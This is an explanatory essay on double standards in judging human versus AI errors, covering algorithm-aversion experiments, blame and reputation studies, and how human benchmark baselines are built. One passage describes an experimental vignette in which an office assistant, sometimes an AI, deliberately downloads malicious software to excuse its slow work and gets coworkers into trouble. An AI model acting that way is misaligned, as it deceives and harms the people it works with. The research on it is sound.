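# Double standards when the same error is judged in humans and in AI systems

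## What counts as a double standard for the same error?

Chatbots, like people who answer questions for a living, sometimes state a wrong date with confidence or give different people different answers to the same question. Since chatbots came into everyday use, commentators have disagreed about whether the public and researchers judge such errors more severely when a machine makes them, and whether it would be unfair to do so.

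The technology writer Miessler (2025), in *Stop Judging AI Using Standards You Don't Apply to Humans*, responds to the criticism that AI output is non-deterministic, meaning that the same request can produce different results. He argues that results would also vary massively if 100 security experts were asked how to do a security assessment, or if one expert assessed the same target ten times over a few months. Yet critics hold the variation only against the AI. Miessler offers no measurements and relies on readers recognising the experience. Hyken (2026), in *Humans and AI BOTH Hallucinate*, gives a smaller example. He called a customer support line, disliked the answer, called again, and got a completely different one from a second agent.

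Axbom (2025) finds it bizarre to defend AI errors by pointing out that humans make mistakes too. He uses a calculator when he wants the right answer every time, and he sees no reason to accept less from a tool because humans are fallible. Marcus, in *Humans versus Machines*, makes a similar point about research, arguing that human error does not fix the limits of current AI. Product Picnic's *AI can make mistakes* makes a complaint in the opposite direction and asks readers to show their colleagues the grace they reserve for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

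Much of this dispute conflates asymmetric standards with double standards. An *asymmetric standard* is any difference in how people measure, interpret or tolerate the same error depending on whether a human or an AI made it. The difference may be fair or unfair, and may favour either humans or AI. A *double standard* is an asymmetric standard that isn't justified by any relevant difference between the two cases.

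An exchange in philosophy shows why the distinction matters. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics demand an unrealistic degree of transparency from automated systems, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, assumes for the sake of argument that the two are equally transparent. He still wants more transparency from AI, because he thinks the hidden processes behind human decisions are more stable, uniform and safe, and he concludes that "there is no double standard". Hill is therefore defending an asymmetric standard while denying that it is a double one. The difference he names may or may not be real, but anyone who defends unequal treatment needs to name one. Someone who alleges a double standard has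 the harder task of showing that no such difference justifies the unequal treatment.

### What a language model is, and how researchers score one

Most of the systems in this dispute are language models. A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text until it is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. They then train it further, for instance by rewarding responses that human raters like. To answer a question, the model generates a likely next piece, adds it to the text, and repeats. The selection usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers. A chatbot is a product built around such a model.

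Marcus points out that a model's true and false statements come from the same process. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) quotes a description of chatbots as "plausibility engines", whose makers optimise for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion, none of which is the same as truth. Marcus's claim that models never check their facts is too strong for assistants that search the web before answering, though their answers may not match what they find.

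Researchers usually test models on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with an answer key or a scoring rule, and report the share of items the model got right. That percentage is less reliable than it looks. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) describes accuracy as compressing several different outcomes into one bit. When output length was capped, 49 of one model's 450 outputs on mathematics questions hit the cap before stating a final answer, and a right-or-wrong score has no separate category for missing answers. The scorer can also be wrong. After a panel re-examined answers that the automatic scorer might have wrongly rejected, one model went from trailing another by 7.89 percentage points to leading it by 6.89.

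### Where the standards can diverge

Suppose a librarian and a chatbot answer the same 100 reference questions, and each gives 8 false answers. The library can still treat them differently at four points.

The earliest is *measurement*. Before launch, the library checks all 100 of the chatbot's answers and publishes an error rate of 8%, but nobody has ever checked the librarian's answers. Published research can have the same gap. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to news questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity available in May and June 2025. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and counting milder issues as well raises the share to 81%. The journalists did not rate human answers to the same questions, so the study has no human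 figure to compare with either number, though it acknowledges that "All media organizations make occasional errors of the type investigated here". The study was meant to find out how assistants handle news, so the missing comparison is not a flaw, but it limits what anyone can conclude about assistants compared with people.

Suppose the library does check both. It may still differ in *interpretation*, meaning what it takes an error to show. One of the false answers gives 1867 instead of 1876. The library sees this as a slip at the end of a long shift if it came from the librarian, but as proof of knowing no history if it came from the chatbot. Miessler mocks inferences of the second kind when he compares calling AI stupid for miscounting the b's in "blueberry" with calling Einstein stupid because he could barely dress himself. Psychologists distinguish *competence*, an underlying ability,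 from *performance*, what someone shows on a given occasion under given conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a student who panics performs badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, observe that researchers consider both possibilities with people but almost only the first with models, so they discount a model's successes far more readily than its failures.

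*Tolerance* is the error rate that the judge will accept. The library might allow its staff 10 false answers in 100 and its chatbot only 2. If both have the same error rate, somewhere between those limits, the librarian passes and the chatbot fails, even though everyone agrees on the count and perhaps on the cause. This is an asymmetry because the limit for the same task depends on who answers. Limits that differ only between tasks are not an asymmetry. *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards of truthfulness in AI, allows that users may want one standard for legal information and another for television recommendations.

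The last thing to compare is *consequence*, which includes blame, correction, withdrawal and retraining. A library might give the librarian a quiet word and a refresher course but take the chatbot offline. Or it might discipline the librarian for the same eight errors and leave the chatbot running under a notice that it can make mistakes. Equivalent consequences are sometimes easy to find. In a passage that Hill quotes, Zerilli and his co-authors liken compulsory software upgrades to compulsory continuing education for professionals. Blame is harder to match because, as *Truthful AI* sets out, a chatbot's falsehood may trace back to its developers, to whoever instructed it, or to a misleading source. Blame may also spread differently. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports that people judge all AIs for the actions of one. The EBU also addresses consequence when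 it demands that AI assistants be as accountable as news organisations, which have processes to identify, acknowledge and correct their errors.

All of this assumes that the two sets of eight errors are alike, which equal totals do not establish. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that human mistakes tend to cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge and often come with an admission of ignorance, whereas a language model's mistakes are scattered and stated as confidently as its correct answers. They were describing the models of early 2025, and they also list failings that people and models share, such as sensitivity to how a question is worded. But if the librarian's eight errors all concerned chemistry and each came with "I'm not certain about this", readers would know which answers to check, which they would not know if the chatbot's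 eight errors were scattered and confident. A lower error limit for the chatbot might then be an asymmetric standard but not a double standard.

### Compared with whom?

Eight errors in 100 may be a good or bad result, depending on the comparison. People arguing about AI tend to shift between comparing it with a perfect answerer, the average person, and the person who would otherwise do the job.

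McNeilly, in *Stop Complaining AI Isn't Perfect*, recalls a panel on higher education at which a professor worried that he could no longer tell students' essays from AI-written ones. A panellist dismissed the worry by saying that AI would never write like Shakespeare, although the relevant comparison was with students. McNeilly traces the demand for perfection to calculators and conventional computers, where a wrong answer meant a bug for someone to find and fix. He proposes comparing AI instead with the "Best Available Human Option", the realistic substitute given the time, money and expertise available. But his essay blurs two standards of comparison. It begins by complaining that people ignore "what the average human can produce" and ends with the best person available, who may be far better than average or may not exist.

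In the library example, the three standards give different results. Suppose the average adult, without reference books, would get 45 of the 100 questions wrong. The chatbot, with 8 errors, falls short of perfection, easily beats the average adult, and ties with the librarian. When the desk is closed at two in the morning, the person who would otherwise answer is the one asking, not the librarian.

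The Content Wrangler's *When Humans Hallucinate* discusses a billboard asking passers-by why they trust AI when nobody would hire a worker who got one thing in ten wrong. The slogan seems to compare AI with the person who would otherwise do the job. The comparison works only if that person is wrong less than one time in ten, which the slogan assumes. When nobody has measured the person's error rate, it is easy to treat it as zero.

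There are other possible standards besides these three. Courts ask what a "reasonable person" would have done in similar circumstances, and *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) stresses that this is not the average person "by any means". A standard for machines can therefore be higher than average human conduct without requiring perfection. Machines can also be compared with other machines. *Forking paths in LLMs for data analysis* (2024) compares a language model that helps with data analysis to both conventional software and a human statistics consultant. It is easier to work out how the software could fail, while the consultant and the model both handle a wider range of requests and vary in what they recommend. Axbom's calculator is like the software and McNeilly's substitute is like the consultant, which explains much of their disagreement.

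Choosing what to compare an AI system with does not determine how much error to tolerate. McNeilly's standard is whether the system matches the available human, but he says this may not be good enough in air safety, nuclear power, certain medical procedures and criminal sentencing, where he expects layers of checks on both humans and AI systems.

### Two kinds of test

A *label experiment* tests whether readers forgive a librarian more easily than a chatbot for the same error. The researcher shows readers the same false answer and changes only the name at the bottom. A *matched comparison* tests whether the librarian and the chatbot are equally error-prone. The researcher gives both the same questions, instructions and aids, and scores their answers the same way. Evidence from one method cannot replace evidence from the other, because the first measures how readers judge an error and the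 second measures how often each answerer makes one.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a clear example of the first kind. The experiment involved more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. The teachers reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong score attached. The score was randomly labelled as coming from a human or an AI and, independently, was randomly too harsh or too lenient. The researchers then measured how far each teacher's revised mark was from an objective rating. When the score was too harsh, the remaining gap was 22% larger under the AI label, but when it was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. Since the work and the wrong score were the same under both labels, the label must have caused the extra gap.

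How the label affected the teachers' thinking is less clear. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) shows that when researchers vary one attribute in a description, participants also change their beliefs about other attributes. For example, people told that an imaginary country is a democracy think it is more likely to be in Europe. Likewise, the label "AI" may lead teachers to assume that the marker has processed thousands of scripts, or that it has never met the pupil. In the Greek experiment, teachers attributed greater ability and responsibility to the algorithm, which accounted for over half of the effect. A label experiment can therefore establish an asymmetric standard, but cannot by itself establish a double standard, because the teachers may have been acting on a belief about accuracy that would be relevant if true.

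Researchers have partial remedies. They can run placebo tests, which ask participants about background facts that the label should not affect. They can also state the background, for example by telling everyone that the marker, human or AI, was right on 92 of its last 100 scripts. Dafoe and colleagues found that this evens out beliefs about the stated details and closely related ones, but not other beliefs. Asking participants to think in the abstract did not work. A more thorough design assigns the attribute by chance within the story, for example by saying that a lottery decided which scripts went to the program. That should stop participants from inferring anything about the pupils, though they could presumably still make inferences about the program.

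The wording of the outcome question also matters. Long before chatbots, social psychologists used related designs to test whether people require more proof of competence from other people they see as lower in status. *Assessing and Blocking Double Standards for Competence*, a review of 17 such experiments, finds substantial support for the idea, but also that asking a specific question about competence often limits the effect. An experiment that asks "is this answer accurate?" might therefore miss an asymmetry that appears when participants decide whose answer to use.

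Comparisons meant to be matched often test humans and AI systems under different conditions. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case in which Lakretz and colleagues found that people outperformed language models at making a verb agree with a distant subject in sentences with clauses nested inside clauses. Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. Given a few worked examples, the models did as well as the people or better, so the original result had reflected preparation as well as ability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took the human test, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences from the test that the model took. Developers with no human baseline must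 explain why.

A good matched comparison can show which items humans and AI systems get wrong, as well as how many. *The Shared Word* (2026) reports on 200 Dutch word puzzles, each with three human judgments. Models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. Yet one recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong. The researchers inspected those puzzles by hand and could not identify a single cause.

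A weakness that humans and AI systems share can hide differences in their errors. *CogBattery* (2026) compares 54 language models with published human results on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. In the *n-back* task, the test-taker must say whether the current item matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier, and some items are lures that match at the wrong distance. The lures tripped up models as they do people, but the models also raised many false alarms on ordinary, non-lure items, at a rate 0.257 above the human one.

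## Do people react more harshly when a machine makes the mistake?

Psychologists have mostly studied this question as *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to choose or trust a human over an algorithm that performs as well or better, especially after seeing the algorithm err. The opposite tendency, giving an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's, is called *algorithm appreciation*. Experiments have found both, and the results depend largely on whether researchers asked people to pick a forecaster, assign blame, rate a company or correct a mark.

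### Giving up on an algorithm after it errs

Drivers who take a slow route on a hunch usually shrug it off, but if their satnav picked the route, they may stop trusting the satnav. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) uses this example to introduce five experiments with 2,367 participants in total.

In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted each one's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were, a second saw only the model's forecasts and errors, a third did both, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for 10 new applicants, at a dollar for each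 forecast within five percentiles of the actual rank.

The model's forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27, so choosing the model would have earned participants $1.78 instead of $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Seeing their own errors did not discourage participants from choosing their own forecasts in the same way. The results were similar when the human forecaster was a stranger and when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task on which people made nearly twice as much error as the model. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both the model and the human make forecasts, and 83% of them saw the model do better. Even those 83% chose the model less often than people who had not seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically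 significant in one of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because people had expected too much at first. In the largest experiment, participants without practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed 6. They expected to get 17 right themselves, but people managed about 2. In the admissions task, the model's errors lowered confidence in it to roughly the level of confidence in the human, and no further. Most people who were equally confident in both forecasters then bet on the human, which is harder to defend, since it cost them money on average.

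Dietvorst and colleagues ran the largest experiment, with 1,036 people, and it confirmed the effect. They ran it as a replication because some of their earlier, similar studies had given weaker results.

### One wrongful rejection, nine reactions

*To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) measured several kinds of reaction to the same error. Participants read about John, whose application for a job or a mortgage was wrongly rejected, and were told that either a human or an algorithm had made the decision. The analysis covered 709 people, who answered on scales from 1 to 5.

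| Reaction | Human erred | Algorithm erred |
|---|---|---|
| The error is acceptable | 2.81 | 2.59 |
| Negative feelings about the outcome | 3.04 | 3.21 |
| Blame | 3.81 | 3.38 |
| Forgiveness | 2.75 | 2.47 |
| Accountability | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Train the person / improve the algorithm | 4.17 | 4.64 |
| Fire the person / stop using the algorithm | 2.44 | 3.38 |
| Nothing can be done | 2.12 | 1.70 |
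| Keep using the company | 2.83 | 2.80 |

All the differences except the last are statistically significant. People found the algorithm's error less acceptable and were more willing to get rid of the algorithm, but they blamed the human more and held the human more accountable. Among the feelings and moral judgments, the larger differences went against the human. Whether the decision-maker was a human or an algorithm explained about 11% of the variation in accountability and 6% in blame, compared with 2% in acceptance and 1% in negative feelings.

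Low forgiveness is ambiguous evidence of harshness. Renier and colleagues interpret both low forgiveness and low blame as signs that people do not apply moral categories to algorithms. That is plausible, since people who assign little blame have little to forgive, but a study that measured only forgiveness would have reported harshness towards machines.

The widest gap in the table, between firing the recruiter and switching off the bank's algorithm, is also the least fair comparison, because firing takes away a person's livelihood and most people wouldn't worry about harming an algorithm. Participants may have wanted just as much to prevent another wrongful rejection in both cases, but been reluctant to fire someone over a single mistake.

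### Companies do better when they can blame an algorithm

Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, studied how people feel about a company after its staff or its software causes harm. In a preliminary test, 403 people read about an investment firm. They rated the firm more favorably when an algorithm's error had lost customers money (4.55 on average) than when a financial manager's error had (3.63). When the story included no error, ratings did not differ significantly between a firm that relied on employees and one that relied on algorithms. Participants therefore seem to have been more lenient about an algorithm's error, not more favorable toward algorithms in general.

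The difference also showed in people's behavior. In one experiment, 157 participants read about an electronics retailer whose Covid-19 fundraising advertisement had referred to "the Chinese Virus". They could then donate some of their $1.50 fee through the retailer. They gave an average of 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had. *Sorry, Siri*, an article from Texas McCombs, the business school where Srinivasan teaches, reports that the whole project included 10 studies and 2,999 participants. In the article, Srinivasan advises companies to say publicly when an algorithm was at fault.

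This leniency mostly disappeared when the algorithm had a human name or was described as learning from data. People rated the investment firm 3.74 when its algorithm was called Charles, compared with 4.25 when the algorithm had no name and 3.63 when a human made the error. In another experiment, people read a story in which Twitter had shown users offensive posts. They rated the company 4.76 if an algorithm had chosen the posts and 4.20 if employees had. The rating was 4.21 if the story called it a machine learning algorithm and explained that it learned from past data.

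The type of task mattered too. In a third story, a university wrongly rejected Asian American applicants. People thought better of the university when an algorithm rather than a person had made a mistake involving test scores (4.46 against 3.99), but worse of it when the mistake involved judging applicants' personalities (3.76 against 4.28). Srinivasan and Abi also report that people reacted more harshly to an algorithm's error when the algorithm had been interacting with the customer. Today's chatbots usually have a name, have learned from data and hold conversations, so a company may gain little by blaming one.

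These results are hard to reconcile with the last row of the table above, where participants were equally willing to keep using the company whoever had wronged John. That experiment measured this with a single question, while Srinivasan and Abi mostly used a five-item scale of attitudes to the brand, and the stories also differed. The leniency towards companies is a repeated finding, but it does not appear in every setting.

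### Letting a machine's harsh mark stand

The Greek marking experiment described earlier is another case in which people resisted a machine's error less than a person's. Goulas and colleagues kept the wrong score at 5 out of 10 and varied the mark the pupil deserved. Teachers saw an exercise with five answers and a list stating which were right. Four were right in the *harsh* condition, so the fair mark was 8, while only one was right in the *lenient* condition, making the fair mark 2.

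In the harsh condition, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark when the 5 came from a colleague and 1.59 points when it came from an AI. The raw difference of 0.20 points grows to 0.30 after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, and the 22% reported earlier is based on the adjusted figure. In the lenient condition, the averages were 1.93 for the colleague and 1.81 for the AI, but these results are uncertain enough that an effect as large as the one in the harsh condition remains possible. In a combined analysis, however, the label's effect differed between the two conditions.

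A preference for AI marking does not explain these results. On a scale from −5 to 5, the teachers' average willingness to let an AI grade was −1.03. They also rated the human marker as more able than the AI in both conditions, so the proposed explanation that they deferred to the AI because they saw it as competent is hard to accept as it stands. Goulas and colleagues point out that the gap in perceived ability was smaller in the harsh condition and suggest that teachers read strictness as a sign of competence. But the teachers rated the marker only after giving their own mark, so some may have been justifying the mark they had just given.

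Deferring to a score also differs from forgiving an error, because a teacher who leaves the AI's 5 in place may not think the AI made a mistake at all. This deference is a double standard in the machine's favour, and it harms the pupil.

### Does one bad AI lower opinion of all AIs?

Manoli and colleagues studied deliberate misconduct, not honest error. In their story, an office assistant, either a human or an AI, downloads malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, which gets coworkers into trouble. In a comparison version, the assistant downloads ordinary software and nothing goes wrong. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant, and others of its kind, were to act immorally.

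In the first experiment, with 720 people, the misconduct damaged the reputations of chatbot assistants and human personal assistants in general by statistically similar amounts. In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal and the questions were about all AIs and all humans. The misconduct raised the rating for AIs from 2.51 to 3.61 when Ezal was an AI, but raised the rating for humans only from 4.05 to 4.15 when Ezal was human.

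*The AI Double Standard* reports a narrower double standard than its title suggests. The AI label changed how far one culprit's behaviour affected opinion of everyone else in the category. But participants judged the guilty human more severely than the guilty AI in both experiments, with averages of 5.30 against 4.53 in the first and 5.58 against 5.17 in the second. (The paper's discussion states the first result the other way round, but its own averages show the human faring worse.) Even after the misconduct, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to act immorally than humans in general.

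Generalising in this way could be sensible. People have met thousands of humans and know how much they vary, so they learn little about humanity from one dishonest assistant, but they have met far fewer AIs. Manoli and colleagues similarly suggest that people see AIs as more alike, though they did not test this. They also cite 13 experiments by Longoni and co-authors on government welfare programmes, in which one algorithm's failure lowered expectations of other algorithms more than one person's failure lowered expectations of other people. Those experiments were about wrong decisions rather than sabotage. They compared algorithms and people with similar duties, so the asymmetry does not depend on asking about humanity as a whole.

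### Preferring a human is a different matter

Two meta-analyses published in 2025 help explain why the results vary so much. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Lu et al., 2025) proposes that people prefer an AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for the decision to be tailored to the individual. If either condition fails, they prefer a human. According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), the evidence came from 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, coders rated each study's setting on both conditions, and the preferences followed the predicted pattern.

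Several of the results above fit this account. People judged the university's algorithm more harshly than its staff when it misjudged personalities, but less harshly when it mishandled test scores. Marking the Greek exercise took little more than counting correct answers, and the teachers let a harsh AI mark stand. When the same teachers wrote down their reservations about AI marking in general, three-quarters of the comments were about its failure to consider individual circumstances, such as illness or trouble at home.

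The airline forecasts fit the two conditions less well. Ranking states needs no personal touch, and participants still had more confidence in the model than in themselves after seeing it err. Among those in the largest experiment who expected the model to be exactly right more often than they would be, most bet on it, as the two conditions predict, but the share was 63% for those who had not seen it perform and 55% for those who had. Seeing the model err reduced support for it even among people who still thought it more accurate.

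*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants in two decades of consumer research. On average, responses to AI were slightly less favourable than responses to humans, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = −0.21). If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to the human option would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to the AI option about 56 times in 100. The aversion was weaker in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to AI with a physical body, such as robots, whereas the meta-analysis by Qin and co-authors found more appreciation for it.

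Most people in these experiments chose between a human and an AI or rated them, often with no error involved, so neither average measures how harshly people react to the same error. Preferring a human adviser is different from judging a machine more harshly for the same mistake. A patient may want a human doctor and still blame a diagnostic program less than a doctor for missing the same tumour, and a commuter may rely on a satnav every day but get angrier at its wrong directions than at a passenger's. A *d* of −0.21 is therefore not the size of a double standard about errors, and its decline in recent years does not show that people have become more forgiving of AI errors.

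The decline is still a reason to be cautious about the older experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues tested a statistical model years before most people had used a chatbot, and the experiments on John's rejection and on company reputations mostly described unnamed algorithms. The marking experiment, the most recent described here, found deference, but its participants were Greek teachers with an average age of about 50 who had a list of the correct answers in front of them.

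### Perfection, learning and intent

One common explanation for this harshness is that people expect machines to be perfect, so a machine's error shocks them more. Participants did expect too much of the airline model, but they also expected too much of themselves. People who had watched the model were not badly disappointed either. In the first airline experiment, they rated its performance at about 3 on a scale from 1 (much worse than expected) to 5 (much better). Dietvorst and colleagues also tested whether people choose a human because they think a human has a better chance of being exactly right. In every condition, participants thought the model was more likely to make a perfect forecast.

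Renier and colleagues tried to change participants' expectations by telling some that the algorithm performed as well as humans and others that it performed better. If high expectations caused the harshness, the second group should have been harsher, but the two groups did not differ detectably in acceptance or negative feelings. This does not rule out the perfection account, because a sentence in a story may be too weak to change a lifelong assumption about computers, but it leaves the account with less support than its popularity would suggest.

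Another explanation is that people excuse humans because humans learn from their mistakes. Participants in the forecasting experiments did rate people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, but Dietvorst and colleagues collected those ratings only for exploratory purposes and did not test whether the belief drove the choice. A later result points the other way, since Twitter's reputation suffered more when people read that its algorithm learned from past data. The readers of John's story were more convinced that an algorithm should be improved than that a person should be trained, and less inclined to think that nothing could be done. They apparently did not regard an algorithm's errors as permanent, but they may have expected someone to repair it rather than expecting it to learn. None of these experiments distinguishes between these expectations.

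Intent explains blame better than it explains reliance. For *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and his colleagues gave people scenarios in which either a human or a machine did something harmful or controversial. They concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. That could explain why people sometimes judge the machine more harshly and sometimes the human. A driver who hits someone by accident can plead good intentions, which a self-driving car cannot. A manager who discriminates may be acting on prejudice, which people are less likely to attribute to software. The earlier studies that Manoli and colleagues review fit this pattern. Several found more blame for self-driving cars than for human drivers in accidents, and another found more outrage at people who discriminate than at AIs that do.

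Srinivasan and Abi make a similar argument about companies. They argue that people see less of a mind in an algorithm, so they hold it less responsible and judge the brand less harshly. They tested this on 251 people who read about a dangerous fault in Fiat Chrysler's cruise control. Participants thought the algorithm was less able to think and plan than the employees, and held it less responsible. But the claim about the brand is less well supported. By the study's coefficients, the greater responsibility assigned to employees when they were at fault lowered opinion of the company by about 0.13 points, while seeing more of a mind in the culprit separately raised it by about 0.38 points. Overall, seeing a mind in the culprit helped the brand in that experiment.

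The algorithm called Charles provides more direct evidence because the researchers assigned the name at random. But the name barely changed how much participants thought a human was behind the error (4.26 out of 7, compared with 4.15 for the nameless algorithm), so it may have affected their judgments in some other way. Intent remains the best of the three explanations for why people blame machines less. It is much less useful for explaining why people abandon a more accurate forecaster, because the airline model had no intent to harm and participants could bet against it without believing that it did.

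## How good is the human performance that models are compared with?

To find out whether AI errs more often than people, researchers need a *human baseline*, which is people's measured performance on the task the model is tested on. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues observe in *Position* (2026) that AI researchers conventionally call a problem solved once a system working alone beats that baseline. But researchers establish baselines in such different ways that the term "human performance" means little by itself.

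### Who takes the test, and under what conditions

*AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, took its human scores from 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 online workers from a pool with experience in testing AI. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which measures how well AI can build AI agents, only two people attempted each task, so the human result depends heavily on who they were. The AI agent did worse than the better of the two on most tasks, but neither side was consistently ahead.

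People also need a reason to try hard. *AwarenessBench* paid $70 for up to five hours' work to everyone whose answers passed its quality checks. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a benchmark of visual puzzles, paid people $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each puzzle solved. The online workers in the complementarity study earned £15 an hour and spent about three minutes on each question. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of experiments on people making decisions with AI help, found that researchers mostly set pay by rule of thumb and did not explain the amount.

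Human scores also depend on which tools people are allowed to use. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), 21 physicians diagnosed cases through the same kind of text exchange as the AI, but the researchers barred them from search engines and all other online medical sources. They did this to measure the physicians' own diagnostic ability, and because search engines now often show AI-written summaries. That is a reasonable aim, but doctors at work can look things up, so the score doesn't reflect their normal working conditions. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested the effect of different resources in a randomised study of 101 American physicians. They did better when they could use GPT-5.4, or any resource they liked, than when they had conventional resources without AI. *AppSci-Bench* let its human participants use an AI coding assistant, so its "human" baseline measures people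 working with a model.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests described earlier, requires developers to report how much time people had. For full marks, developers must also report how long people spent on a typical question and what motivated them to do well. The standard treats this as the human counterpart of developers' efforts to get the best performance from a model. The comparison is not matched if a developer tries dozens of prompts on the model but gives tired volunteers one attempt.

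### The same five people can score 70%, 84% or 97%

After a test, researchers have to combine many people's answers into one score. Suppose five people answer 100 questions. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake on a question doesn't make anyone else's more likely. Their average score is 70%.

Now suppose the researchers let the five vote, and count the group as right whenever at least three of them are. The chances are:

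- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose which three or four people are right. The total is 0.837, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. A model that scores 78% is therefore eight points above the average person and six points below the majority of five, even though both comparisons use the same human answers.

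Some benchmarks use a more generous rule and count a task as solved by humans if at least two people solved it. For the same five people, that gives 1 − 0.3⁵ − 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ = 0.969, or 97%.

Gaps this large occur in practice. In *ARCANA* (2026), a set of 200 analogy puzzles, people averaged 69%, but at least two people solved 96% of the puzzles. One of the other puzzles required Kepler's second law of planetary motion, which only one of six participants knew. In the *ARC-AGI-2* sessions, 62% of attempts succeeded, whereas *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people solved 100% of the tasks, because at least two of the 2 to 10 people who tried each one succeeded. The two figures cover different sets of tasks, because the organisers left out many that they had tried on people. The 100% is good evidence for the report's claim that people can solve every task without training. It does not mean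 that a typical person would get full marks, so it is the wrong number to compare with one model's average.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) gives two conditions for voting to improve accuracy: individuals must do better than chance, and their errors must not be highly correlated. Suppose everyone gets 50 of the 100 questions right, and the other 50 contain a trap that each person avoids only 40% of the time. The average is still 70%. But on the trap questions, a majority of the five is right only 32% of the time, so the group's score falls to 66%. A model that scores 68% would then do worse than the average person but better than the group.

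Group size also matters. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), people sorted research pitches into four levels of quality. A majority vote of junior researchers was right 40.8% of the time, compared with 39.7% for a panel of experts. Junior panels reduced to the size of the expert panels were right 36.1% of the time.

If people's answers are combined by vote, it seems fair to combine several of the model's answers in the same way. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) did this for emotion recognition, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. GPT-4o was more accurate than individual people, but groups of people were more accurate than groups of GPT-4o answers, with an estimated accuracy of 99.8% against 95.9% on one measure. This is probably because a model's repeated answers are too similar for their errors to cancel out. Whether the model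 or people came out ahead therefore depended on whether answers were compared individually or in groups.

### How language leaderboards declared superhuman scores

Between about 2018 and 2023, researchers working on language understanding competed on public leaderboards that listed a human score alongside those of the systems. By 2023 the human score had fallen to eighth on SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks, and thirtieth on SQuAD2.0, a reading test. Some researchers spoke of superhuman performance. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Declerck et al., 2023) investigated where the human scores had come from.

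Four of the SuperGLUE tasks show how much the methods varied. WiC requires deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, MultiRC and BoolQ require answering questions about a passage, and RTE requires deciding whether one statement follows from another. The last column gives the best result among the five leading systems.

| Task | How researchers got the human score | Share of the test that people took | Human score | Best system |
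|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC | Average of individual scores | 21% | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| MultiRC | Majority vote of four people | 100% | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| RTE | Majority vote of five people | 17% | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| BoolQ | Majority vote of five people | 3% | 89.0 | 92.4 |

The systems always answered every test question. On BoolQ, the human score comes from 100 of the 3,245 questions. With a sample that small, a gap of 3.4 points could easily be due to chance.

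Workers who supplied the human baselines were paid from $3.60 an hour on one reading task to $23.75 on six other tasks. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that the low rate partly explains why systems did so much better than people on that reading task, but they had no experiment to test this. In the first version of SQuAD, the creators measured human performance by comparing one worker's answer with those of other workers. Workers had to highlight the shortest phrase that answered the question, so an answer with an extra word might not count as an exact match. The best system beat the human score by 8.3 points on exact matches.

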